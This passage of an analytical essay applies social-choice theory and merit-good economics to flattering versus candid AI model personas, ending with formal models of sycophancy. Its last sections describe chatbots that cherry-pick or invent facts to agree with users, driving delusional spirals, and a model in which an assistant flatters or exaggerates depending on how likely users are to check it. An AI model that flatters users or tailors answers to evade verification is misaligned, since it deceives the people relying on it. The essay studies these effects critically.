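Ann's preference is meddlesome because her own interests are not at stake, though her motive is kinder than that word suggests. She is being paternalistic, since she thinks flattery would be bad for Ben. If Ben's own good justifies a limit, the argument for it should be about what the persona does to him, and Ann's wishes add nothing to that argument.

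### Bargaining rights away

Gibbard preferred to keep the Pareto condition and limit rights. He appealed to a libertarian tradition in which people may trade their rights away. Under his rule, someone gives up the final say over a pair of outcomes if using it could lead, through a series of responses, to an outcome he likes no better than the one he was avoiding. Those responses can come from other people using their own rights or from unanimous preferences.

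In the example of the single trial, Ann gives up her right to reject x in favour of z, because Ben could then replace z with y, which she likes even less than x. Ben keeps his right to replace z with y. If he uses it, the unanimous preference for x over y leads to x, his favourite, and the worst that can follow is a return to z, where he began. The rule therefore selects x, and Ann uses the flattering persona she did not want.

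In the wall example, Gibbard's rule gives both people the colour they dislike. Suzumura finds this "rather hard to swallow", and such a result is probably harder to accept in an assistant that someone consults every day than in a bedroom wall.

The objection would be weaker if Ann and Ben had made a deal, since two adults can agree that she will put up with the flattery if he stays away from it. A rule that treats them as though they had agreed is very different. A real deal would also be hard to enforce, because Ann could turn off the flattery, or Ben could type "take my side" into his custom instructions, without the other knowing.

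Suzumura asked whether foresight could replace a contract, assuming that each person can predict how the other would respond to every plan. In a case with the same structure as the four rows, the swap both people prefer can then be stable, but so can the outcome of free choice. If one person wants to match the other and the other wants to differ, no outcome is stable in Suzumura's sense.

The economist Jerry Kelly thought Gibbard's rule made people give up their rights too easily. He argued that people who end up with an outcome they like exactly as much as the one they were avoiding have lost nothing, so they should keep their rights. Suzumura proved that after this small correction, no rule works for every set of rankings, even without the Pareto condition. He then tried protecting the rights only of people who prefer the same option for themselves whatever others choose. With three or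 more people, that version still conflicts with a weak form of the Pareto condition.

Any rule of this kind also requires a lot of information. To know whether she still had the right to a plain assistant, Ann would need to know what everyone else preferred, which rights they had and how they might use them. She might just be able to find this out in a flat of two, but she could not do so for all of ChatGPT's users.

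### Rights as freedom to act

Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, names several writers, including himself and the philosopher Robert Nozick, who think Sen's theorem rests on a misleading description of liberty. Nozick thinks people settle some features of the world by using their rights, and society can choose only among the possibilities that remain. On this view, a right does not determine how society ranks outcomes. If Ann turns down the trial, which rules out x, and Ben accepts it, which rules out z, only y remains and no ranking is needed.

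Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), tested Sen's description against the ordinary right to choose one's own shirt. In their example, which Suzumura reprints, a conformist and a non-conformist each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants their shirts to match and the non-conformist wants them to differ, but neither knows what the other will wear. Each chooses the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. Given their full rankings, the conformist wears blue and the non-conformist wears white.

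The conformist would have preferred both of them in white. That outcome differs from the actual one only in the colour of his own shirt, so Sen's condition might well give him the final say between the two. If it does, society should not have reached the actual outcome, and his right has been violated even though nobody interfered with him. The result is stranger still if each man has the final say over every pair of outcomes that differ only in his own shirt, because every possible outcome then violates somebody's right.

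Two colleagues could be in the same position with their assistants if one wanted their presets to match and the other wanted them to differ. A right to select Candid doesn't include a right to match a colleague's preset. Gaertner and his co-authors therefore proposed describing rights as a game form, which lists what each person may do and the outcome of each combination of actions, without reference to anyone's preferences. ChatGPT's settings menu is almost a game form, because each user may pick any preset and gets the one they picked.

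This is a more convincing account of a right to choose a persona, but it doesn't remove the conflict with the Pareto condition. Ann and Ben can both have unrestricted use of the menu and still end up in the third row when both prefer the second. The three economists believed that the conflict persists under virtually every plausible concept of rights. In *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) later identified the properties of a game form that produce the conflict, under various assumptions about how people play.

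In Ann and Ben's case, the remaining conflict doesn't seem worrying, because all they lose by choosing freely is some control over each other. The game form starts from a list of permitted actions, so it leaves open the more important question of what belongs on that list. When someone proposes a fixed limit on personas, the dispute is about whether the list should include an instruction such as "always take my side".

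### When Ben's choice harms Ann

So far Ann has had nothing to lose from Ben's persona. Suppose instead that his assistant keeps agreeing that he does more than his share of the housework, and he stops paying his half of the rent. Ann now wants him to give up the persona because it costs her money. She could still use it safely herself, so she still ranks the outcomes z, x, y, and Ben's ranking is also unchanged.

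A rule that uses only rankings has to treat the two cases alike. Under Blau's criterion, Ann is a meddler in both. Under Sen's solution, Ben gets the persona in both if he keeps the final say between y and z. That result is good when Ann merely disapproves, but bad when she is paying his rent. As Suzumura notes, nothing in the formal statement of Sen's condition ensures that a protected pair really is a personal matter, so someone has to decide that beforehand.

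Soon after Sen published the theorem, Hillinger and Lapham argued that there is no general presumption in favour of freedom when one person's choices "impinge on the welfare of others". Sen (1971) replied that this would protect a person's freedom only as long as nobody minded. Liberalism would then be an "empty box", he wrote, because it would require nothing that the Pareto condition did not already require. He thought people need liberalism when they want to read a book, wear a dress or express an opinion and others think they shouldn't.

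Recent work shows how much protection the narrower kind of liberalism gives up. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) contains a condition that protects a person's preference between two options only if everyone else's utility is the same under both, whatever happens. This condition and a limited form of the Pareto condition hold together exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its treatment of uncertainty meets one further requirement. But utility here represents what people prefer, so if Ann's utility falls because she finds Ben's assistant contemptible, the condition no longer protects Ben's choice, just as it would not protect a decision to stop paying the rent that lowered her utility.

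Sen's objection is convincing for contempt, but his examples do not include anything like the rent. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, separates the two cases by giving each person an interest as well as a preference. In his version of Mill's principle, a change is permissible if it meets these requirements for some group of people:

- everyone in the group likes the new situation at least as much as the old one;
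- at least one of them likes it more;
- it serves the interests of everyone outside the group at least as well.

If the group is the whole of society, the last requirement no longer applies and the change is an ordinary Pareto improvement. Mill's principle therefore permits every Pareto improvement and some other changes. Ben can be a group of one, so he may start using the persona if Ann merely disapproves, because her interests are unaffected, but not if she loses rent. The principle doesn't remove Sen's circle, since it permits all three steps round it in the original example, but it distinguishes these two disputes even though the preference rankings are the same in both.

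Green also proved that Mill's principle and the Pareto condition can coincide. One of his assumptions is that nobody is paternalistic, meaning that if a change serves my interests at least as well and everyone else likes it at least as much, I should like it at least as much too. The disapproving Ann violates this assumption because she would rather Ben didn't use the persona, even though he wants to and it doesn't harm her interests. So Green's result does not cover disputes in which people disapprove of each other's assistants on principle.

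Suzumura instead added information to the rankings about who is worse off. A person may not use a right if the alternative is at least as good for whoever is worst off. He proved that rights limited in this way are compatible with the Pareto condition. But the results for Ann and Ben are odd, because the worse-off person gets their first choice even for the other's assistant. Being worse off is a reason for help, but hardly for control over a flatmate's settings. If Ben is worse off than Ann whatever happens, the rule selects x and Ann has to use the persona. If Ann is always worse off, it selects z and Ben has to do without it.

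Even when everyone agrees that Ann has lost money, it is disputed whether Ben's choice of persona is still within his personal sphere. One could say that a choice is no longer purely his if it sets back someone else's interests. One could also say that the persona remains his business and only the unpaid rent is Ann's, because withholding the rent is what wrongs her. The second answer seems better if the persona only slightly raises the chance that he stops paying. If it made most people in his position stop, treating the two decisions separately would be artificial. Experiments are needed to measure such effects, because Sen's theorem does not address their size.

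### Raters who share one model

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to an earlier stage, the training in which people rate an assistant's sample replies. Mishra argued that developers who combine the raters' views democratically can respect the private ethical preferences of at most one rater. Mishra concluded that no model can suit everyone, and that developers should instead build models for particular groups of users and disclose how they combine their raters' votes.

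Mishra's example has two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2), and that its agenda is too complicated for either label (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. A has the final say between 1 and 3, which puts 3 above 1, and B has the final say between 2 and 3, which puts 2 above 3. This gives the consistent order 2, 3, 1, although Mishra concludes that the result is inconsistent. The order also matches the raters' only unanimous preference, which is for 3 over 1.

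To get Sen's circle, B would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3. Both raters would then prefer 1 to 2, while their private decisions would put 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. But B's first choice would then be for the model to call the party fascist, which doesn't fit Mishra's description of B as someone who feels strongly that it isn't. The mistake doesn't affect Sen's theorem, and a better example could replace this one.

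A more serious difficulty is that two statements about a party do not differ only in some private feature of one rater's life. When A gets the final say on whether the model calls the party fascist, A also decides what B and everyone else who uses the model will read. It is hard to see why a liberal would give any single rater that power. Disagreement among raters is mostly a problem of how to make a joint decision fairly, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Mishra also discusses, fits it better than Sen's paradox. Arrow showed that with three or more options, no way of combining rankings can meet a few mild conditions unless one person dictates the result.

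Letting each user choose a persona is much closer to Sen's original case. Ann can have a plain assistant while Ben has a flattering one, and neither has to read the other's replies. Persona settings are a modest version of what Mishra recommends, since they let one underlying model suit different people. But they also bring back the meddling that Sen wrote about, because Ann may object to Ben having an assistant that calls the party fascist, even though hers never will.

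All users of a product share some features, including the default persona and any fixed limits. Ben can have the final say over his own warmth setting but not over a fixed limit, because that limit would also bind Ann. Mishra's proposal that developers disclose how they combine people's views makes most sense for these shared features.

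## Candour as a merit good, flattery as a demerit good

If Ann disapproves of Ben using a flattering persona, her disapproval is no reason to take it away from him, but she may be right that it is bad for him. Economists use the term "merit good" for something society judges people should have more of than they would choose, such as education, and "demerit good" for something they should have less of, such as liquor or tobacco. If candour from an assistant is a merit good and flattery is a demerit good, there may be a case for limiting the personalities users can select even when nobody but the user is harmed.

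### Musgrave's concept

The economist Richard Musgrave introduced the idea of merit goods in 1957, while sorting the work of government into three jobs: providing services, redistributing income, and keeping employment and prices stable. Free hospitals for the poor and subsidized housing did not fit well into any of them. They redistribute, but the recipient gets a hospital bed or housing instead of cash to spend as he likes. Musgrave thought it was sometimes right to interfere with people's choices in this way, because people can choose irrationally. Ver Eecke, in *The Concept of “Merit Good” and the History of Economic Thought*, reports Musgrave's example of people who buy a second car or refrigerator before providing for their children's education.

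In *The Theory of Public Finance* (1959), Musgrave contrasted merit goods with goods such as national defence. A market supplies too little defence because it protects people whether or not they pay, so a government that provides it is giving people something they want. A market could supply merit goods, but people spend their money on other things. Musgrave wrote that the government steps in "to correct individual choice" (quoted in Desmarais-Tremblay, *A genealogy of the concept of merit wants*). He acknowledged that this could mean a majority interfering in other people's wants, but thought that an informed group in a democracy could sometimes be right to impose its decision on everyone else.

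Musgrave later put more weight on shared values. In a 1987 dictionary entry, reprinted as *Merit Goods* (2018), he wrote that the term is best applied where community values restrain individual choice. Members of a community may accept its values even when their own preferences differ, as when someone who never visits museums is content to pay for them. *Musgrave and the Idea of Community* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2021) quotes a passage in which he suggested that a society might restrict drugs or prostitution on similar grounds, as "offences to human dignity (quite apart from potentially costly externalities)".

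### Costs to the user and costs to others

A demerit good is bad for the person who consumes it, whereas a negative externality is a harm to someone else. Cigarettes involve both, because they damage the smoker's lungs and the smoke reaches people nearby. A flattering persona could involve both too. If Ben's assistant tells him that a weak business plan is brilliant and he loses his savings on it, he is harmed as the consumer. If he also talks his sister into investing, her loss is an externality.

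Irrational choice is easy to confuse with harm to others, and Musgrave did so in his own example. He described parents who buy a second refrigerator before paying for their children's schooling as choosing irrationally. But the parents may know exactly what they prefer, and it is their children who go without schooling.

Garfinkel (1970), in *Merit Goods, Consumer Sovereignty, and Efficiency*, argued that economists did not need the concept of merit goods. Many people want others to be healthy, so they benefit when someone else visits the doctor. Garfinkel called such effects valuative externalities, because they depend entirely on what people value, and distinguished them from technological externalities such as infection. He thought Musgrave's merit goods were simply goods with valuative externalities, and that an efficient policy would count both kinds of externality.

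For personas, this would make a disapproving neighbour's distaste a harm that Ben does to her. Garfinkel supposed that most academics would want to ignore what prudes feel about other people's dirty books, but many people would still want to count altruistic concern for other people's health. He could find no objective rule for telling the two apart, and concluded that efficiency and liberalism are probably incompatible. It is simpler to count what the persona does to Ben and leave out how his neighbours feel about it.

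### Does candour qualify?

Candour means telling a user what the evidence and the merits support, even if he would rather not hear it. A candid reply can still be warm.

Arguments for merit goods usually reject some part of consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should get what they choose. In *The normative problem of merit goods in perspective*, Desmarais-Tremblay (2016) splits this principle into the assumption that people choose rationally and know what is good for them, and the norm that only individuals' preferences should count towards social welfare. Arguments from poor information or weak will challenge the assumption, while those from fair shares or community values challenge the norm.

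The argument from poor information seems to fit candour best. The Australian economist John Head thought the central feature of a merit good was that many people cannot judge its benefits correctly. Someone who asks an assistant whether he was in the wrong presumably doesn't know, so he is badly placed to notice when the answer is flattery. Mill wrote of education that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation", and something similar may be true of candour. The user may not learn from experience either, because friends who drift away seldom explain why.

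In 1983 the economist Agnar Sandmo suggested a way to correct for poor information without overruling people's tastes. A planner would use better estimates of how likely each outcome is, but keep people's own valuations of the outcomes. Suppose Ben would count losing a friend as a loss of 40, and assumes that a flattering persona will never lose him one. If the real chance is one in ten, the planner would count an average loss of 4 from the persona, based on Ben's own valuation of a friend.

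Weak will is a different problem, because the person already knows better. ArtsJournal's *Book diary May 19* (2022) traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought a man could be unjust to himself by letting the irrational part of his soul frustrate the rational part. Ben might decide on Sunday that he wants the truth about his novel, then switch the flattery back on after a bad Tuesday. Musgrave thought that imposing someone's "higher" preferences on his "lower" ones stays within consumer sovereignty. His argument is most convincing when Ben has said which preference is the higher one. It would support letting Ben lock his settings so that a change takes a day to take effect, but it gives a company much less licence to overrule the choice he makes on Tuesday.

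The argument from fair shares draws on the economist James Tobin, who argued in 1970 that every citizen should be sure of a minimum of certain scarce goods, such as medical care and basic shelter. Rich people can pay lawyers, editors and coaches to tell them when they are wrong, while a poorer person may have only a free chatbot. This unequal access is a good reason to include a candid mode in free plans, but it does not justify taking a flattering persona away from anyone.

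Community values, the justification Musgrave came to prefer, could support a limit even on a user who is well informed, strong-willed and happy with his choice. The philosopher Charles Taylor gave the example of Québec, where French speakers treat their language as a common good and protect it with laws that override some individual choices. A society might value candour in a similar way. But Musgrave was describing people who accept the value themselves. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued that people may vote for things they would not buy, so Ben might vote for honest assistants and still choose a flattering one at home. If he would also vote against honest assistants, the community's value starts to look like the neighbour's distaste, held by more people.

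Candour can therefore fairly be called a merit good, in the sense that someone should make sure people can get it. The case for calling flattery a demerit good is weaker, because a little unearned praise on the morning of an exam may do a nervous student more good than harm.

### A mode built for long-term well-being

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a way to supply candour without prohibiting anything. It argues that developers should offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. Users would have to opt in, and the ordinary assistant could remain the default, since immediate approval is a reasonable target for coding or summarizing.

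Their argument starts from the way raters compare single replies, which doesn't measure later effects on the user. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals and the assistant keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is comforting and may well be right, but over several weeks such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship, and no rating of a single reply would detect this. Changing the assistant's tone wouldn't help much, since OpenAI's sample replies for Friendly, Efficient and Cynical all reassure a user whose message has gone unanswered.

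Anderson and colleagues would instead train models on later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. The easiest method is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. A developer could also train a model to predict a conversation's outcome from part of it. The most demanding method is to compare whole conversations by their results, which requires asking users about them days or weeks afterwards. Anderson and colleagues concede that such measurements are difficult and raise privacy problems, and want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible.

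Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. Suppose Ben wants to leave his job to sell candles. The concierge would write his resignation letter, the collaborator would work through the figures with him, and the coach might ask how he would pay the rent if sales were half what he hoped. The coach should briefly explain its objections, citing the evidence or Ben's own goals. Ben could then overrule it, change his goals or switch the assistant to another role.

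They keep this override partly because heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance and drive users away. They think a challenge is more likely to succeed if the assistant justifies it and the user stays in charge. The override is also their answer to the worry that a company would impose its own contested idea of a good life. They admit it does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and menu layouts still steer people, and they want these choices audited as well.

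Their comparison of a good assistant to a diligent parent who doesn't hand over candy on every request fits badly here, because a child cannot overrule a parent. Their comparisons with mentors and therapists are closer, because an adult chooses a therapist and can leave. The people who leave may be the ones who most needed to hear the objection, so an opt-in coach will mostly serve users who already want candour. Experiments are needed to find out how many users do.

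Anderson and colleagues also say that a well-being mode should include constraints against harming others. These constraints need separate treatment because letting Ben override the coach is easy to defend when only his rent is at stake, but much harder when his brother could be harmed. If the constraints existed only in an opt-in mode, they would protect his brother only when Ben opted in.

### An example with numbers

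This example uses invented numbers only to illustrate how harm to the user and harm to other people combine. Ben values a flattering persona at 10 compared with a plain assistant. He overlooks a harm to himself of 4, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing a friend he values at 40. He also ignores the harm the persona does to other people.

| Cost to others | Ben's 10 minus the cost to others | Minus his own cost of 4 as well | Result |
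| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | Allowing it is best on either count |
| 8 | 2 | −2 | A ban pays only if Ben's own cost counts |
| 12 | −2 | −6 | Harm to others is enough for a ban |

The harm Ben overlooks to himself changes the answer only if the harm to others is between 6 and 10. Below 6, the persona is worth having even after subtracting both harms. Above 10, other people lose more than Ben thinks he gains, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on what is good for him. If the persona harmed no one else, the harm he overlooks would have to exceed 10 before a ban made him better off.

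Counting distaste can also change the answer. Suppose Ben's persona costs others 3, and people who merely disapprove of it would together pay 5 to stop him. Adding their 5 brings the total to 8, and a ban is then worthwhile if Ben's own cost counts too, even though nobody has lost any more money, safety or reputation than before.

### Warnings, charges, defaults and bans

A perfect warning would make Ben notice his own loss of 4, so that he valued the persona at 6. He would still use it if other people lost 8, because their loss doesn't fall on him. If the warning also described their losses, he would give up the persona only if he cared about those losses more than three quarters as much as his own. Warnings are therefore better suited to demerit goods than to externalities.

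A charge could cover both the cost to others and the cost to himself that Ben overlooks. If he had to pay only the 8 that he costs others, he would keep using the persona, since he believes he is getting 10. A charge of 12, which adds the 4 he overlooks, would stop him. If the cost to others were only 3, the combined charge would be 7 and he would rightly keep the persona.

Charges have an advantage over bans when users differ. Suppose Carla values the persona at 15, and her use has the same total cost as Ben's, 12, of which 8 falls on others. Her use has a net value of 3 and his has a net value of −2. Allowing both to use it gives a total of 1 and a ban gives 0, but a charge of 12 stops only Ben and gives 3. The charge is hard to set because the cost to others depends more on what Ben talks about than on which preset he selects. He could also avoid the charge by typing "take my side" into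 a plain assistant. For a user who had already allowed for her own risk of 4, the charge would count that risk twice.

Defaults mainly affect people who don't care much. Suppose 20 users value the persona at 10 each and 80 value it at 1. Each user overlooks a harm of 4 to himself and causes a harm of 3 to others. If the persona is the default, nobody sees a reason to change it. The 20 keen users add 60 to the total, but the other 80 subtract 480, which leaves −420. If the plain assistant is the default instead, and switching takes effort worth 2, only the 20 keen users switch and the total is 20, compared with 0 under a ban.

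Even leaving out harm to users themselves, the plain default scores 100 and the flattering one −20. A developer could therefore defend the plain default solely by its effects on other people, without claiming to know what is good for users. The default does little, however, when the harm comes from people who badly want the flattering persona, since they will take the trouble to switch.

Even when the harm to others is 12, banning the persona may not be the best remedy. Suppose a fixed limit stops the assistant from endorsing accusations it has no evidence for. If this reduces the harm to others from 12 to 2 and the persona's value to Ben from 10 to 7, the net benefit is 5 before subtracting the harm to Ben himself and 1 afterwards. Both are better than the 0 from a ban.

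### Objections and replies

Charles McLure, a former student of Musgrave's, thought that merit goods had no place in an economics based on individual preferences. As Desmarais-Tremblay summarizes his argument, either a merit good is really a case of externalities, which economists already have a word for, or it overrides what people want, and economists should not recommend it. In Ben's case, an economist who followed McLure would count the 8 and ignore the 4.

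One reply is that Ben's choice deserves less deference if the product helped to shape it. Musgrave complained in 1959 that advertising was "screaming at" modern consumers to sway their choices. An assistant that praises a user's judgement every day could influence the user in a similar but quieter way. Ver Eecke cites a more general reply from Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, that giving preferences absolute authority is itself an ethical position, which treats a preference that comes from manipulation or false belief as no less valid than any other. These replies show that the 4 can matter, but not that anyone else can measure it.

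A more practical objection is that the regulator may make mistakes. *Merit goods* (Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay, 2021) notes that an intervention meant to correct a market failure may leave people worse off than doing nothing. In Ben's case, with a cost to others of 8, a ban does more good than harm only if his own cost is more than 2. If a regulator estimates his cost at 4 and it is really 1, the ban causes a net loss of 1. Nobody has measured a cost like this precisely enough to tell 1 from 4 for a particular user, and it surely varies between users. A company making the estimate would also profit more from some answers than from others.

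Mistakes do less harm when users can undo them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who call their view libertarian paternalism, argue that some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, so whoever arranges the options should arrange them to help people while leaving them free to choose something else. The argument applies well to assistants, since every assistant has to start with some persona. If a candid default is wrong for Ben, he only has to switch. But leaving the choice open doesn't show that the default is good. Mark White, quoted by Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay, calls nudges "delivery mechanisms for merit goods", so somebody still has to argue that candour is a merit good.

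Anti-perfectionists object to that argument even if it is correct. Perfectionism is the view that the state may promote good ways of living because they are good. Its opponents reply that free adults disagree about what makes a life good, and that the state should not take sides. Desmarais-Tremblay recounts Friedrich Hayek's fear that talk of communal needs would let a ruling elite impose its own preferences. One user may admire a life of hard truths, while another may think that kindness matters more and that he hears enough hard truths at work.

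Liberal perfectionists such as Joseph Raz answer that personal autonomy is itself part of a good life. On this view, candour deserves special support because it helps people run their own lives by whatever standard they hold. Ben can't pursue even his own idea of success if his assistant misleads him about the candle business. Raz thinks that governments may encourage worthwhile ways of living and discourage worthless ones, but should not coerce people over choices that harm nobody. That would permit a candid default or public money for a coaching mode, but not a ban on flattery imposed for Ben's own good.

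Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay explain that Musgrave rejected benevolent despotism and thought merit goods needed the people's direct or indirect support. The population had to be able to accept the policies if it deliberated under ideal conditions. A company that changes a persona setting overnight has not met that standard, though users can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a state.

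### Children

These objections have much less force when the user is a child, and the comparison with a parent and candy, which fits Ben badly, is about right here. Mill restricted his principle to adults, and consumer sovereignty assumes a consumer who can judge what he is getting. Compulsory schooling overrides what many eight-year-olds would choose. The economist Kaushik Basu defended it by appeal to retrospective choice, or what people would choose looking back, and the same test could apply to an assistant. A woman of thirty may be glad that her assistant told her at twelve that an essay needed more work, or that it encouraged her when nobody else did.

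It doesn't follow that parents should always decide. If a father gives his daughter a flattering homework tutor because it keeps her quiet, his choice harms her, much like the children in Musgrave's refrigerator example. Restricting what he may choose for her can then be justified by harm to others, without claiming to know his interests better than he does.

A rule for children can also reduce adults' privacy, because a developer has to know who is a child and may check everyone's age to find out. The argument for such a rule weakens as children grow up. A sixteen-year-old can judge flattery far better than a six-year-old, so a persona that is unsuitable for the younger child may be fine for the older one. Neither example determines what Ben should be allowed to choose.

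## Formal models of how private persona choices could affect shared beliefs

Economists and cognitive scientists have modelled whether agreeable assistants drive people apart, as might happen if Ben's assistant backs Ben in a disagreement with Ann and Ann's backs Ann. Their results differ depending on what they assume, especially about how much users know. Hardly any of the models include a persona. Most vary how far an assistant slants its answers towards its user, so a persona setting matters in them only if it changes the slant as well as the tone.

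### Two users and a slanted adviser

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents the simplest model, using it to explain why a sycophantic assistant brought participants with opposing views closer together in the paper's experiment. Suppose Ann and Ben each guess how much this winter's heating bill will differ from last winter's. Ann expects it to fall, Ben expects it to rise, and each consults an assistant.

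1. The assistant has a forecast, s, which equals the true change plus a random error.
2. It sends each user the message m = s + βd. Here d is +1 for Ben and −1 for Ann, and β is the size of the slant.
3. Ann and Ben cannot see β, but they know its average, β̄, and correct for it. Ben subtracts β̄ from his message and Ann adds it to hers.
4. Each settles on a weighted average of their starting guess and the corrected message, which gets a weight of w.

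Ben ends at (1 − w) times his starting guess plus w(s + β − β̄), and Ann ends at (1 − w) times hers plus w(s − β + β̄). When we subtract Ann's final guess from Ben's, the forecast s cancels out. If Δμ is the gap between their starting guesses, the new gap is (1 − w)Δμ + 2w(β − β̄). Advice therefore changes the gap by w[2(β − β̄) − Δμ], which is Conlon and Schwardmann's formula.

In hundreds of dollars, Ben starts at +1 and Ann at −1. The forecast is for no change, and they each give the advice half the weight.

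| Slant beyond what they expect | Ben's guess | Ann's guess | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (no advice) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 2.5 |

Advice drives Ann and Ben further apart only if its slant exceeds what they expect by more than 1, which is half their original gap. That threshold is the same whatever weight they give the advice. Only the unexpected part of the slant matters, so a slant of 5 has no effect if both users expect 5. Users who underestimate their assistant's sycophancy therefore converge less.

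Conlon and Schwardmann don't discuss persona settings, but it seems to follow that a slant the user knowingly selected may distort less than one he acquired without noticing. A user who typed "take my side" has a reason to discount the reply, while one whose assistant has learned from two hundred chats that he likes reassurance may not know he should. Knowing the slant also makes the advice more useful, since users in the model give less weight to an assistant whose slant they are unsure of. For example, suppose the variance (a measure of uncertainty) is 1 for each user's starting guess, 0.75 for the forecast and 0.25 for the slant. The advice then gets half the weight. If the users knew the slant exactly, the advice would get four sevenths, and the gap between the users would shrink to about 0.86 instead of 1.

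I would not put much weight on this inference where the label misleads. A user who selects Friendly expects warmth, and if the setting also makes the AI agree with him more, he chose it without knowing that. Users in the model also care only about being right, but someone who asks for flattery may prefer it to being right. Ann and Ben don't affect each other in the model either. If they share the heating bill, the gap gives a rough idea of how much they have to argue about, but the model leaves out third parties, such as a brother whom one of them accuses of theft.

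### How a rational user can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, reached a much more worrying result. An ideal Bayesian is someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In their model, such a user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which they are. In each of 100 exchanges with a chatbot, she states an opinion at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. It then replies either impartially, by reporting one of them at random, or sycophantically, by making whichever claim best supports what she just said, even if it has to invent one.

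At first, Chandra and colleagues assume that the user believes every reply is impartial. Each reply then multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure that they are once the replies pointing that way outnumber the others by 12. The researchers counted this as a catastrophic spiral and simulated 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy. Hardly any users spiralled when every reply was impartial, and half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even a rate of 10% produced significantly more spirals than a rate of zero. At the highest rate, the other half of the simulated users became convinced of the truth, though only by luck, so the United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* is wrong to describe the spiral as "structurally guaranteed".

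Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the spirals but didn't end them, because it could still mislead the user by choosing which true facts to tell her. In the model, a fact picked at random supports the false view 40% of the time. But when the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a chatbot that can choose between two true facts finds one that supports her 64% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues also tried telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and letting her estimate how often. She spiralled much less often, though still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Her rate of spiralling fell once more than 60% of replies were sycophantic, because flattery that frequent is easy to notice. This supports the idea that a slant the user knows about does less damage. But when the chatbot flattered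 her using only true facts, the flattery was harder to detect, and the risk kept rising with the rate of sycophancy.

If such a user starts at 50–50 and is right about how common each rate of sycophancy is, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood to at most 1 in 99. Even a small risk per person can affect many users of a popular product. Chandra and colleagues cite a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

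### Why the two models disagree

The first difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann's users expect a slant, while Chandra's user at first expects none. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some of Chandra's informed users spiral too.

Whether a user can correct for a slant also depends on its type. In the heating-bill example, the assistant adds a number to its forecast, and a user who knows the number can subtract it to recover the original forecast. Chandra's chatbot leaves facts out or makes them up, which a user can't correct by subtraction. Real sycophancy is probably closer to this, as when an assistant mentions only the evidence for Ben's side.

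The third difference is that Ann and Ben ask only once, so the advice can't change what they ask next. In Chandra's model, a reply that makes the user a little more afraid of vaccines also makes her more likely to voice that fear in the next round, and the chatbot then supports it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann's main prediction is about the average gap, while Chandra and colleagues count people who end up at an extreme, so both can be right about the same population. With the variances used above, and a slant that is normally distributed around its average, the unexpected part of the slant exceeds 1 in about 2% of cases. Advice would then narrow the gap on average but still drive a few people apart.

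Neither model can show how many real users are harmed. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers but did not fit them to real conversations. They suggest that a user who passes 99% confidence might cancel a vaccination appointment, but they model only her belief, not whether she cancels or whether anyone else catches the disease as a result.

### A reason to flatter even if nobody rewards it

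Du and colleagues attribute sycophancy mainly to training on people's ratings. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, describe a different cause that would remain even if agreement earned no reward.

In this model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is, for example by citing its score on graduate mathematics. A user with a legal question can't tell whether the assistant is equally reliable on law, and the company wants her to think it is. A reliable source gives its own evidence a lot of weight, so its answers will depart a long way from what she already believed, while an unreliable source should stay closer to her view. To appear reliable, a weak assistant therefore exaggerates, giving answers further from her view than its evidence supports, instead of agreeing with her.

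Checking reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Cheng and Reshidi measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, and in one of their examples the assistant's advertised reliability is 0.97 but its actual reliability is 0.3. Suppose its honest estimate of Ann's heating bill is $10 above what she expected. Under their formula, the assistant would report about $18 above if she never checks, about $12 above if she checks a quarter of all answers, and $10.60 above if she checks every answer.

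But people may be more likely to check answers that surprise them than answers they expected, which gives a weak assistant a reason to stay close to the user's view. In the same example, if the rate of checking rises steeply from zero to a quarter as answers become more surprising, the assistant's best policy is to be sycophantic in about 85% of its estimates and exaggerate the rest. Cheng and Reshidi prove that honest reporting is never the best policy, whatever the pattern of checking. Sycophancy disappears as the assistant's real reliability approaches the advertised level.

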